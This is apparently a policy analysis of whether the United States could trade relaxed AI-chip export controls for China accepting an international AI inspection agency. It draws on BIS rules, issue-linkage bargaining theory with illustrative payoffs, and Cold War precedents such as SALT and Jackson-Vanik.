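# Trading chip export controls for Chinese participation in AI governance

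## The chip controls, the proposed agency and the exchange between them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines that make them, and has usually refused to grant one. Several researchers have proposed an international AI agency, an intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced AI and check that its members, including the United States and China, follow them. No such agency exists, and a state with ambitions in AI has reasons to keep inspectors out. The United States might overcome China's reluctance by relaxing its export controls in exchange for China accepting the agency.

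The United States might agree to license sales of a stated class of chips to China if China declares every data centre above a stated size and admits the agency's inspectors. The licences would continue for as long as the inspectors are admitted. Haydn Belfield sketched a version with more parties, the "Secure Chips Agreement", in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Exporting countries would withhold large quantities of the best chips from any state that had not satisfied the agency's safeguards (reporting, monitoring and inspection).

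American regulators have already written a definition that could serve for the class of chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, moved one group of chips from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets ceilings for the group of 21,000 on "total processing performance" and 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 falls under both ceilings, as does the H20, a chip several times weaker that Nvidia built to fit earlier American limits on sales to China. Because BIS can already license the H200, a negotiator would have to offer more than the present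 rule does, perhaps assured approval or a higher ceiling.

### Why chips, and who can withhold them

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations on data, and models have tended to become more capable as that number grows. The computing power required is called compute. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. One chip at the very top of the H200 class, doing 8-bit calculations at its theoretical peak, would need about 120 years to perform that many. A thousand of them would need about six weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their peak.

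*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can exclude a buyer from advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. Export controls rely on exclusion, while an inspectorate would rely on detection and counting, so both sides of the exchange depend on the same hardware. However, the workshop report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists better algorithms, fine-tuning and openly available models as reasons why hardware controls alone probably cannot prevent misuse.

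Exclusion works because few firms can supply the hardware. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the advanced AI chips sold worldwide, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply other machines and materials, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the specialised memory. American firms also lead in chip design software.

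The United States therefore holds a strong position, but one that depends partly on its allies. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that if Washington alienated Japan and the Netherlands, they could slow their cooperation on chipmaking equipment or even roll back existing restrictions. In a bargain with China, Washington could license American chips by itself, but it would need Dutch consent to include Dutch lithography machines.

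### How the controls work

The controls apply to chips whose performance exceeds a published threshold. BIS (2022) began the present system by requiring a licence to export such chips to China. It announced that it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless given a reason to approve. Thresholds give firms a reason to design chips that fall just below them. BIS (2023) revised the controls a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

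Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer can need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States. The rule applies if the chip meets the performance threshold, the exporter knows that it is bound for China, and either specified American software or technology went into making it or a major component of the factory derives from such technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains the rule by noting that manufacturers outside the United States produce many of the controlled chips and rely on American software, technology or tools to do so.

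BIS also restricts chipmaking equipment, because denying China chips would achieve little for long if China could make equivalents. In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the threshold for logic chips, which perform calculations, was advanced transistor designs of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below. Two kinds of memory chip had separate thresholds. BIS applies a presumption of denial to equipment licences for Chinese-owned factories that meet these thresholds, and decides case by case for multinationals' factories in China. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are not American.

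In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment, including some foreign-built machines that contain chips dependent on American technology. It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting, so a Chinese firm that could manufacture good processors would still need this memory.

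A firm headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even at a site in another country, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026 guidance. A Chinese developer could still rent chips in, for instance, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, without anyone exporting a chip to China or to a Chinese firm. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments.

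According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres, so smaller customers can still rent compute. That limit is about 570 chips at the top of the H200 class, enough at theoretical peak to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in eleven weeks.

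### The agency as a ladder of commitments

"Joining an international AI agency" could mean anything from sending a delegation to accepting a limit on what Chinese laboratories may build. The table divides participation into six levels, with each higher level requiring more of a member.

| Rung | What each state would do | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular talks | Send officials to meetings on AI at fixed intervals | Attendance only |
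| 2. Incident notification | Tell the others about serious AI accidents or misuse | Only if the incident becomes visible abroad |
| 3. Shared testing standards | Test models for agreed dangers by agreed methods | Repeat the tests on released models |
| 4. Declared data centres | Register large sites, their chips and their owners | Compare with chip sales, power use and overhead images |
| 5. Inspections | Admit the agency's staff to the sites | Count chips and examine records on the spot |
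| 6. Binding limits on training | Keep training runs below a ceiling, or within set conditions | Measure what the chips compute |

The United States and China have agreed to try the two lowest rungs. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after the September 2026 summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for that November. Neither step obliges China to reveal anything about its computing capacity. Declaring its data centres, a higher rung, would do so, and that change is more political than technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of chips, owners and locations as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year. But a list of where a country keeps its most valuable computers is also useful to foreign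 intelligence services.

Inspections raise the same worry more sharply, since inspectors might see trade secrets or military work. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared the problem with three types of nuclear agreement and was fairly hopeful that substantial preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors have managed before. Engineers would need methods for checking hardware without exposing the owner's data. Governments would need to set up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps once they had the will, which supports taking the steps in order.

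Binding limits are much further off. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power draw and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but only if the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters built into the chips would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. An agreement signed now could therefore include declarations and limited inspections well before it could include a training ceiling that either side would trust.

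### What the controls are for

In October 2022, BIS wrote that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up their decisions and logistics, improve autonomous systems and design weapons, including nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese state was using AI to monitor its citizens. The rule was meant to limit China's access to chips for those uses. Neither the rule's statement of purposes nor the press release mentions easing the controls in return for anything, so bargaining was not a declared aim. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would allow bargaining as an aim, since it permits controls that significantly further US foreign policy.

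The 2022 documents come closest to an exchange in a clause about enforcement. American officials visit foreign buyers to confirm that goods are where they should be, and in China they need the government's cooperation to do so. BIS announced that it would put a buyer on a watch list if the host government blocked a check for 60 days, and that after another 60 days the buyer could lose most access to American technology. This made access to technology depend on allowing inspections, but the policy applied only to individual firms and served only to enforce the controls themselves.

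The aim of the controls has widened since then. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the November 2026 rule as meant to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models, whatever the models are for. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the whole series of rules as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, civilian as well as military. In 2022 BIS complained that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which goods served forbidden uses. Inspectors who could distinguish permitted from forbidden uses would address part of that complaint. But if a capable Chinese model is itself the danger, confirming that a data centre is training one would not reassure Washington, which would need binding limits on training.

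*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) offers a useful way to sort these aims. It is mainly about third countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and it distinguishes strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. Applied to China, these become denial, promotion and leverage.

Supporters of denial want to prevent China from gaining the capability. They tend to expect sudden and decisive advances in AI, which would make even a short delay very valuable. Those who favour promotion want American firms to sell widely. They mostly expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and they fear that customers who can't buy American chips will build or buy a rival product. Winter-Levy gives the example of American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign competitors to grow. Leverage means withholding or granting chips to change what another government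 does. Some of its advocates, including the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, would ask only for AI safety and security measures in return. Others would ask for trade terms, military bases or votes at the United Nations.

Trading chips for an agency is leverage in Heim and O'Keefe's narrower sense. It fits badly with the other two aims, denial and promotion, because a government set on denial will not sell chips even in return for a good inspection agreement, and one set on promotion will sell them without waiting for an agreement. The January 2026 rule on the H200 is an example of the second problem, since all its conditions apply to companies or laboratories and none requires anything of the Chinese government. Exporters must show that American customers will not go short, shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an American laboratory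 must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

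## How linking two issues can produce a deal

To use chip licences as leverage over Beijing, Washington would have to make them conditional on Chinese government actions. Scholars of international relations call it issue linkage when agreement on one issue depends on agreement on another. Most of the well-known proposals for linkage in the 1970s came from governments trying to extend their power over one issue to others. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, set out another reason for linkage, based on mutual interest. A government that would lose from an agreement on one issue may accept it if the other side concedes on a second, much as two people trade goods they value differently.

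Payments could also secure a concession, but governments often cannot pay each other openly. *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations* (Willett, 1980) suggests linking issues with offsetting gains and losses where direct payments are not feasible. An American president is very unlikely to ask Congress to pay Beijing for admitting inspectors, but could offer chip licences without such a vote.

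### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. They show how much better or worse off each government would consider itself compared with a situation where there is no agency and controls are not relaxed.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | +6 | -3 |
| Relaxed controls alone | -4 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

Beijing would veto a deal that only created the agency, and Washington would veto one that only relaxed the controls. Both would accept the package because each gains more on the issue it cares about than it loses on the other. If the agency were worth only 3 to Washington, the package would leave it 1 worse off, so there would be no deal.

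The two governments could still disagree about terms. Suppose Washington relaxed only part of the controls and the values shrank in proportion. Beijing would break even at 60 per cent of the full relaxation, where Washington would gain 3.6. If Washington instead relaxed the controls fully but accepted an agency with two-thirds of the powers, Washington would break even and Beijing would gain 3. Both sides would gain from many packages between these extremes, but each would push for the one it prefers. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, describes cooperation as two problems for states, first agreeing on one of many possible deals and then enforcing it.

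Adding up the table also assumes that the value of one issue does not depend on what happens to the other. That is doubtful here, because both halves of the exchange concern the same hardware. If inspectors could show Washington what the exported chips were computing, Washington might lose only 2 from relaxation instead of 4, and its gain from the package would rise to 4. But if the agency also capped training runs, the chips might be worth only 2 to Beijing, which would lose 1 from the package and refuse it.

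Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, traced linkage to changes in how governments understand issues. As governments learn more and revise their goals, they redefine what counts as an issue and which issues belong together. Washington might therefore come to treat chip sales and inspections as parts of one problem, after earlier treating them as a separate export rule and diplomatic proposal.

### Promises and threats

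Instead of promising to relax the controls, Washington could threaten to tighten them unless Beijing accepted the agency. If tightening would leave Beijing worse off by 4 and accepting the agency would leave it worse off by 3, Beijing would prefer to accept, and Washington would gain its 6 without giving anything up.

That makes threats tempting, but they carry different risks from promises. Washington gives something up for a promise only if Beijing agrees. A threat hurts Washington only if Beijing refuses, because Washington must then either carry it out, at some expense to American firms, or reveal that it was bluffing. A successful threat also leaves Beijing 3 worse off than before, so Beijing would have good reason to abandon the agency as soon as it found other chips.

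Threats seem to lead governments to negotiate. *International Power* (2025) measures one country's power over another by how much more the other depends on its exports than the reverse, giving extra weight to goods that buyers cannot easily replace. Over 20 years of data, a rise in this power made threats to disrupt trade more credible and led to more bilateral engagement and negotiation. However, negotiations held under threat may not produce an agreement.

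Whether an offer counts as a promise also depends on the starting point. Relaxed controls are a gain for Beijing compared with today. But a Chinese negotiator could instead compare the offer with the situation before October 2022 and regard it as the second half of a threat, because Washington would be returning something it had taken away and Beijing would be left with the burden of the agency.

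### When each side must pay first

The example so far assumes that both governments keep their word. Suppose instead that each takes its own loss first and receives its benefit only if the other complies. If Washington thinks Beijing will comply with probability p, Washington's expected net gain is 6p - 4, which is at least zero only if p is at least 2/3. If Beijing thinks Washington will comply with probability q, Beijing's expected net gain is 5q - 3, so q must be at least 3/5 for Beijing to avoid an expected loss.

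These thresholds are high for two rivals. If each government thought the other had a 65 per cent chance of complying, Beijing would expect to gain 0.25 and Washington would expect to lose 0.1. Washington would therefore refuse a deal that would benefit both, even though it thought Beijing would probably comply.

The doubt is reasonable, because each side would gain by cheating. If Beijing admitted the inspectors, Washington would get 2 by delivering the chips and 6 by withholding them. If Beijing kept the inspectors out, Washington would lose 4 by delivering and nothing by withholding. Washington would do better by withholding in either case, and the same reasoning applies to Beijing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. It creates a commitment problem, because neither government can make its promise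 believable just by repeating it.

According to *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and must trust the other. If Washington issued licences only after inspectors had entered the data centres, it would need to trust Beijing much less, but Beijing would need to trust Washington as much as before.

Repeating the exchange can give both governments a reason to comply. Fearon models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same states. Suppose that the numbers in the table are annual and that either government would end the exchange permanently after one breach. Cheating would bring Washington 6 once and then nothing, while complying would bring it 2 every year. Let w be the weight Washington gives each year relative to the year before. Complying is then worth 2/(1 - w) in total, which is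 at least 6 when w is at least 2/3. Beijing's threshold is 3/5. These thresholds are the same as before because in both calculations they equal the cost of complying divided by the benefit.

A government that expects to leave office soon would have a low w. A government that expects rapid progress in AI might too, since a single year's advantage could then matter more than many later years of trade. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the chips themselves would give Beijing more bargaining power in the future.

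Linking two issues can strengthen enforcement by putting more at stake. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, extended the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a state could answer a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* shows that if the issues are separable, a state's surplus incentive to comply on one helps make up for a shortfall on the other. The effect is stronger if the issues are substitutes, because losing cooperation on both then hurts more than the sum of the two separate losses.

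Linking can weaken enforcement when the two goods are complements. Processors and high-bandwidth memory are a plausible example, since a data centre needs both. Losing access to either would do most of the damage of losing both, so a threat to withdraw both would add little. Washington might then get more enforcement from two agreements, each backed by its own threat, than from one agreement covering both goods.

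### What an offer reveals

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, and each acts knowing that the other is doing so. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that the other side may interpret an offer to link two issues as a sign of weakness as well as of willingness to compromise, and that this can prevent states from reaching such compromises. In his model of a crisis that could end in war, a state knew privately how well it expected to do by fighting, and an offer to link could suggest that its prospects were poor.

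In the chip case, Beijing might infer that the controls were failing, or that American chipmakers would soon persuade Washington to drop them. In the example, the deal gives Beijing 2, but relaxation without the agency would give it 5. If waiting did Beijing no harm, and it thought the chance of unconditional relaxation was above 40 per cent, it would do better to refuse the deal. The January 2026 rule on the H200 gives Beijing some reason to hold out, since none of the rule's conditions bind the Chinese government.

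*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) partly answers Morrow. In its model, a state makes demands on two issues and may be willing to fight over either, both or neither. Making a demand carries no penalty in itself, so with only one issue at stake a demand would convey no information. With two issues, a state can make one demand more believable by giving up the other.

Trager illustrates this with numbers. The opponent initially sees a 60 per cent chance that the state would fight over the first issue. If the state declares that only the first issue matters, the opponent becomes certain that the state would fight for it and concedes it. The state could bluff by claiming that both issues matter, which would give it a 64 per cent chance of winning both and a 36 per cent chance of war. But a state that cares only about the first issue does better by being honest, with an expected value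 of 45 rather than 39.2, because the bluff puts that issue at risk.

By the same logic, if Washington admitted that it could accept Chinese access to a certain class of chips, its insistence on inspectors might become more convincing. This would work only if Beijing were open to interpreting the admission that way. Trager's model also has an outcome in which the opponent treats every compromise as weakness, so nobody offers one and the belief is never corrected. Both models concern bargaining under the threat of war, and they cannot settle how Beijing would interpret an offer about export licences. They do suggest that Washington should avoid appearing willing to relax the controls even without a deal.

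### Evidence from European alliances

Theorists recommended linkage for decades before anyone tested it systematically, partly because archives preserve treaties much better than failed talks. Researchers could therefore count successful negotiations that used linkage, but not failed ones. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combined a database of European alliances with new data on negotiations that had ended without one, which Poast found by searching diplomatic histories. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

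Poast looked for negotiations in which a party offered economic cooperation alongside the military terms. In 1816, for instance, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain would help only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. Poast then matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, accounting for factors such as military size, the number of states involved and whether they were neighbours.

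By one estimate, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. That could be too high, because historians may have left out trade offers made during talks that failed. Using only minimal assumptions about these missing offers, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 percentage points.

The evidence is limited because only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Governments may also have offered trade mainly when they already expected to agree. Matching can correct for this only if the recorded characteristics of the negotiations reflect what the governments expected.

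Poast later examined the years from 1815 to 1859 and found the opposite result: trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He urged great caution because the sample was so small. A reasonable explanation for the reversal is that a concession helps secure a deal only if the other side wants it, and many governments in this period did not regard freer trade as a benefit and suspected Britain's motives for promoting it. Free-trade agreements became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860.

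Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, also tested whether linked agreements last. It examined buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and are therefore risky allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those with other alliance arrangements, and their partners committed fewer opportunistic violations.

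These results are some evidence that linkage helps produce agreements, but they apply poorly to trading chips for inspections. The European governments were considering whether to fight on the same side, so trade that enriched a partner could also strengthen the alliance. Selling American chips to China would strengthen a rival, which gives Washington a reason to hesitate that a typical government in Poast's data did not have.

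### How a link can block agreement

Linking two issues can also prevent a deal that the parties could have reached on one issue alone. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) studies adding and subtracting issues as moves in a negotiation. Adding an issue can create or widen the range of terms both sides would accept, but it can also narrow or eliminate that range.

Suppose a channel for reporting AI incidents is worth 1 to each government, so both would accept it by itself. If Beijing insisted on relaxed export controls as part of the same package, Washington would gain 1 and lose 4, so it would reject the whole package, including the channel. Such a demand could have prevented modest agreements like the incident channel that the two governments announced after their September 2026 summit.

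Adding another issue could also spoil the larger exchange. If Beijing added a demand that was worth 1 to itself but left Washington 3 worse off, Beijing's total gain would rise to 3 and Washington would lose 1 overall. Dropping the demand would restore the deal. Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding and subtracting parties. For instance, including ASML's lithography machines in the package would give the Netherlands a veto.

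*Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) also found mixed effects when it modelled countries connected by trade and cross-border pollution. In this model, requiring agreements to cover both issues sometimes made cooperation among many countries more viable and sometimes made no difference, but it could also hinder cooperation.

Linking issues also raises the transaction costs of negotiating. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the pioneers of the idea, Sebenius as well as Tollison and Willett, emphasised this increase. Specialists in export licensing and specialists in inspecting data centres would have to finish their work together, so a delay in either group would hold up the other.

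Once a deal is signed, the link that discourages cheating can also spread a dispute from one issue to the other. If Washington suspended licences because a Chinese company had diverted some chips, Beijing might expel the inspectors. Both governments would then lose the agency because of a few shipments.

Beijing might also refuse to link the issues because it wants to keep inspections off the agenda. It can keep them out of negotiation by rejecting them in principle, but once it asks for chips in return for accepting them, only the number of chips is left to negotiate. If Beijing thought it would lose 8 from the agency instead of 3, relaxed controls worth 5 would not make up for the loss, and refusing to discuss inspections would be sensible.

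### Conditions for the exchange

The theory and Poast's evidence suggest four conditions to check against the facts.

1. The two governments value the issues differently. Washington must value the agency more than the controls it would give up, which a government set on denial would not, and Beijing must value the chips more than freedom from the agency's demands.

2. Beijing wants the concession and does not expect to get it anyway. In the example, the deal fails if Chinese factories become good enough to reduce the value of relaxed controls from 5 to below 3. It can also fail if Beijing expects American commercial pressure to deliver the chips for nothing.

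3. Each side can see whether the other is complying, and can see it early enough to respond. This is easier for Beijing, whose companies would know whether licences and chips were arriving. Washington would have to find out whether China had declared all its large data centres, and in the example it is also the side that needs more confidence.

4. Both governments can deliver what they promise. Willett warned against treating nations as single rational actors, and a figure such as +2 for Washington conceals chipmakers who would gain and security officials who would object. Davis (2009), in *Linkage Diplomacy*, a study of the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902 to 1923, concludes that governments are more likely to offer economic side payments in areas where these will not harm the ruling party's key interests. A president who can issue licences today might still be unable to assure Beijing that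 Congress or a successor would leave them in place.

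## What linkage achieved with the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran

Most of the governments in Poast's data were choosing allies. Since 1969 the United States has tried linkage with adversaries, offering the Soviet Union, North Korea and Iran things they wanted in return for restraint. The results are mixed, and in some cases the two sides would probably have reached much the same agreement without linkage.

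### Nixon's arms talks

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet government was eager to start talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. Nixon wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and calming the Middle East. "Talking on the strategic arms issues is certainly the carrot," he told the National Security Council that month. In a letter of 4 February, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, he argued that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long. The previous administration had tried to shield agreements from disputes elsewhere. Nixon intended to time the arms talks according to progress on the Middle East and Vietnam, and to keep the option of holding no talks at all.

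This link was much looser than a trade of chips for inspections would be. Nixon wrote that he did not mean to create artificial links between specific points, and his letter contains no list of what Moscow had to do. That left him free to judge each case, but Soviet leaders could not know how much restraint would be enough.

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, against making the talks depend on political concessions, because he thought this might backfire. A Soviet diplomat told one of Nixon's aides that Moscow was highly sensitive to any attempt to use one subject to "blackmail" it on another. He also said that Moscow had only limited influence over the Vietnamese communists and the Arab states, so Nixon may have been asking for something it could not deliver. But the Soviet leaders were willing to discuss all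 these subjects at once. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that after their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Nixon a message saying so, Kissinger wrote to the president that "we have the 'linkage'".

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, when neither conflict was close to a settlement. In 1972 Moscow had a chance to apply linkage of its own. North Vietnam attacked the South with Soviet weapons, and Nixon responded by bombing the North and mining its harbours, three weeks before a planned summit in Moscow, according to Kissinger in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*. The Soviet leaders received Nixon anyway, and the two sides signed the first SALT agreements. Both governments apparently wanted them enough to tolerate each other's conduct in Vietnam.

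Hardt, in *The Prophet as Statesman* (1984), judges that SALT succeeded as arms control but was disappointing as leverage. The agreements did not stop Moscow from supporting the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, arming Marxists in Angola in 1975 or invading Afghanistan in 1979. The historian McCauley, in *Cold War II, 1979–1985*, also concludes that linkage had failed by the mid-1970s. Neither can show how Moscow would have behaved without the talks. Linkage may have failed partly because the United States also wanted arms limits, which made a threat to withhold them hard to believe. Washington kept negotiating a second SALT treaty even after the Soviet intervention in Angola.

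### Trade and Jewish emigration

Washington could withhold trade with less damage to its own security. In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, so that they faced the same tariffs as most countries' exports. Moscow also agreed to repay part of its wartime Lend-Lease debt, but most of the payments depended on receiving that status. The agreement needed legislation, so Congress could add a condition.

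Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny most-favored-nation trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) describes their amendment as a direct reaction to severe limits the Soviet Union placed on emigration in late 1972. Kissinger had been pursuing freer emigration privately. In *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir extract published in Time, he claims that his approach increased the number of Jews leaving each year from 400 in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and that Moscow had promised 45,000. Jackson demanded 100,000 emigrants of all nationalities.

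Kissinger and Jackson reached an informal compromise in October 1974, and Congress passed the trade law that December. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. Kissinger explained the Soviet reasons in a statement (Ford Library, 1975). The agreement had promised an unconditional end to trade discrimination and was to run for three years. Under the new law, the president could waive the emigration condition for only 18 months at first, and had to tell Congress that he had received assurances about Soviet emigration. Moscow considered this interference in its domestic affairs and warned that it would repudiate any claim that it had given them.

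Congress had also made the reward much smaller by limiting new lending to the Soviet Union by the Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances American exports, to $300 million. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in American credits, so the limit was less than 1 per cent of what they wanted. Kissinger called the limit "undoubtedly an important factor" in their decision. He suggested that they had weighed the gains from trade against the intrusion into their affairs and decided the exchange was no longer worth it.

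After the refusal, Jackson argued in JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* that weakening the condition would reward a Soviet breach of good faith. But Dobrynin (1975) wrote in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* that Jackson sent an aide to the administration with a proposal to raise the credit limit to $1 billion over four years. Dobrynin also wrote that Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being, because an increase would encourage opponents of détente. If his account is right, the American officials responsible for the exchange were asking Moscow to withhold what Congress had demanded. However, Dobrynin had a reason to make the refusal look successful to his superiors.

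Emigration figures partly support both sides of the argument. JTA's *Behind the Headlines* reports that Jewish emigration reached almost 35,000 a year in 1972 and 1973, then fell to 13,221 in the year after the amendment passed. Moscow's refusal cannot explain the whole decline. When Kissinger and Rockefeller met Dobrynin the day after it became public, they described emigration as already well down on the previous year. Emigration rose again in 1978 and 1979, and from 1989 to 1991, when Moscow was seeking trade benefits. Trade was at most part of the reason in the second period, because Mikhail Gorbachev was also loosening many other controls. Moscow seems to have let more people leave when it expected something in return, but refused to accept a public legal condition in exchange for very little.

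Restricting trade was also a weak way to pressure the Soviet Union. President Jimmy Carter cut off most grain sales to the country in January 1980 to punish it for invading Afghanistan. The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other suppliers instead, American farmers complained, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

### Weapons as bargaining chips

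In arms control, a bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or threatens to build, partly to trade it away. Nixon's first was Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. He originally proposed it for defense rather than bargaining. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Nixon and Kissinger wanted Safeguard to stop small or accidental attacks and to protect American missile sites.

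Moscow was expanding its long-range missile force and wanted an agreement that limited only defences. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, and *Nixon and Arms Control* describes the Safeguard missile-defence system as the leverage they relied on. Safeguard gave them leverage only if Moscow believed that the United States would build it. In January 1970 the State Department warned that if Congress refused to fund the system's second phase, Moscow's incentive to accept mutual limits on defences might shrink "almost to the vanishing point".

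Congress did fund part of the system, largely because it might be traded. The government's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972) acknowledge that the full Safeguard could not have passed Congress under any circumstances. Even a version with four sites tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip". Most of the system was therefore easy to give up. The treaty allowed each country two sites, and an accompanying five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The notes present this as a good bargain because it interrupted Soviet programmes and left the United States free to put several warheads on each missile.

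Safeguard probably helped Washington get the freeze, because Moscow had wanted to limit defences alone. It was less important in securing the treaty on defences, which Soviet leaders already favoured. In 1970 American negotiators offered to restrict missile defences to the two capitals, apparently expecting a refusal. Moscow accepted, and according to the National Security Archive, Nixon and Kissinger then spent about a year trying to get more sites approved.

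A bargaining chip can also win supporters who do not want to give it up. Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop long-range cruise missiles in 1973, partly for use in the next round of SALT. By the time he wanted to bargain with the missiles, military leaders had come to value them and opposed strict limits.

NATO governments reduced this risk in December 1979 by announcing a missile deployment and, at the same time, an offer to trade it away. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. Under the "dual-track" decision, the United States would place 572 new missiles in Europe from 1983 and meanwhile negotiate limits on such weapons on both sides. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its equivalent missiles. Soviet negotiators refused, and walked out of the talks in November 1983 when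 the first American missiles arrived.

Four years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The two countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 1,846 on the Soviet side and 846 on the American, and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The deployment almost certainly mattered, since Moscow had refused the same basic exchange when the American missiles were only a plan. But enough missiles had been in place to threaten Moscow for several years before the treaty, and Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 was probably just as important. By 1987 NATO's military commander, General Bernard Rogers, and others wanted to keep the American missiles, but they could not easily stop a trade that Reagan had been offering in public for six years.

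Reagan would not limit missile defence in exchange for cuts in nuclear weapons. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and the two leaders also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. In return, Gorbachev wanted SDI testing confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but promised to share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev said he could not take the promise seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines.

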